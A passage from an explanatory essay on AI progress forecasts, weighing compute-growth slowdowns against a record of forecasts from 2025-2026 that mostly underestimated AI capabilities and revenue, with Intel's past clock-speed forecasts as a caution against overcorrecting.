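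Even a real slowdown may matter less than it sounds. Moore's 1975 revision halved the number of doublings a year, and processors still gained 25 million times as many transistors over the 50 years to 2021. In the illustration, levelling off spending reduces five years of growth in effective compute from about 760,000-fold to 1,300-fold. That is an enormous difference, but 1,300-fold is also an enormous increase. If time horizons kept their current relationship to effective compute, they would double about every seven months, close to the pace of 2019 to 2025, which was already fast enough to surprise people. (The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is a reason not to rely on that relationship.)

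### The recent record of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

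The errors were large on some questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94 percent by September.

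People who follow the field closely made similar mistakes. Cotra's January forecast for time horizons looked too low within weeks. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. The forecasters who expected the boost from reinforcement learning to fade in 2026 also underestimated progress.

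This record is a good reason to distrust a forecast of an early slowdown based only on a feeling that the pace cannot last. But the failed forecasts all covered the same 18 months, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If progress was unusually fast in that period, nearly every forecast would have been too low. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

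Forecasts can also be wrong in one direction and later in the other. Intel's 1989 forecast of clock frequency was far too low, and its forecast from around 2001, after a decade of faster growth, was far too high. Anyone who responded to the first error by raising their forecasts would have made the second one worse.
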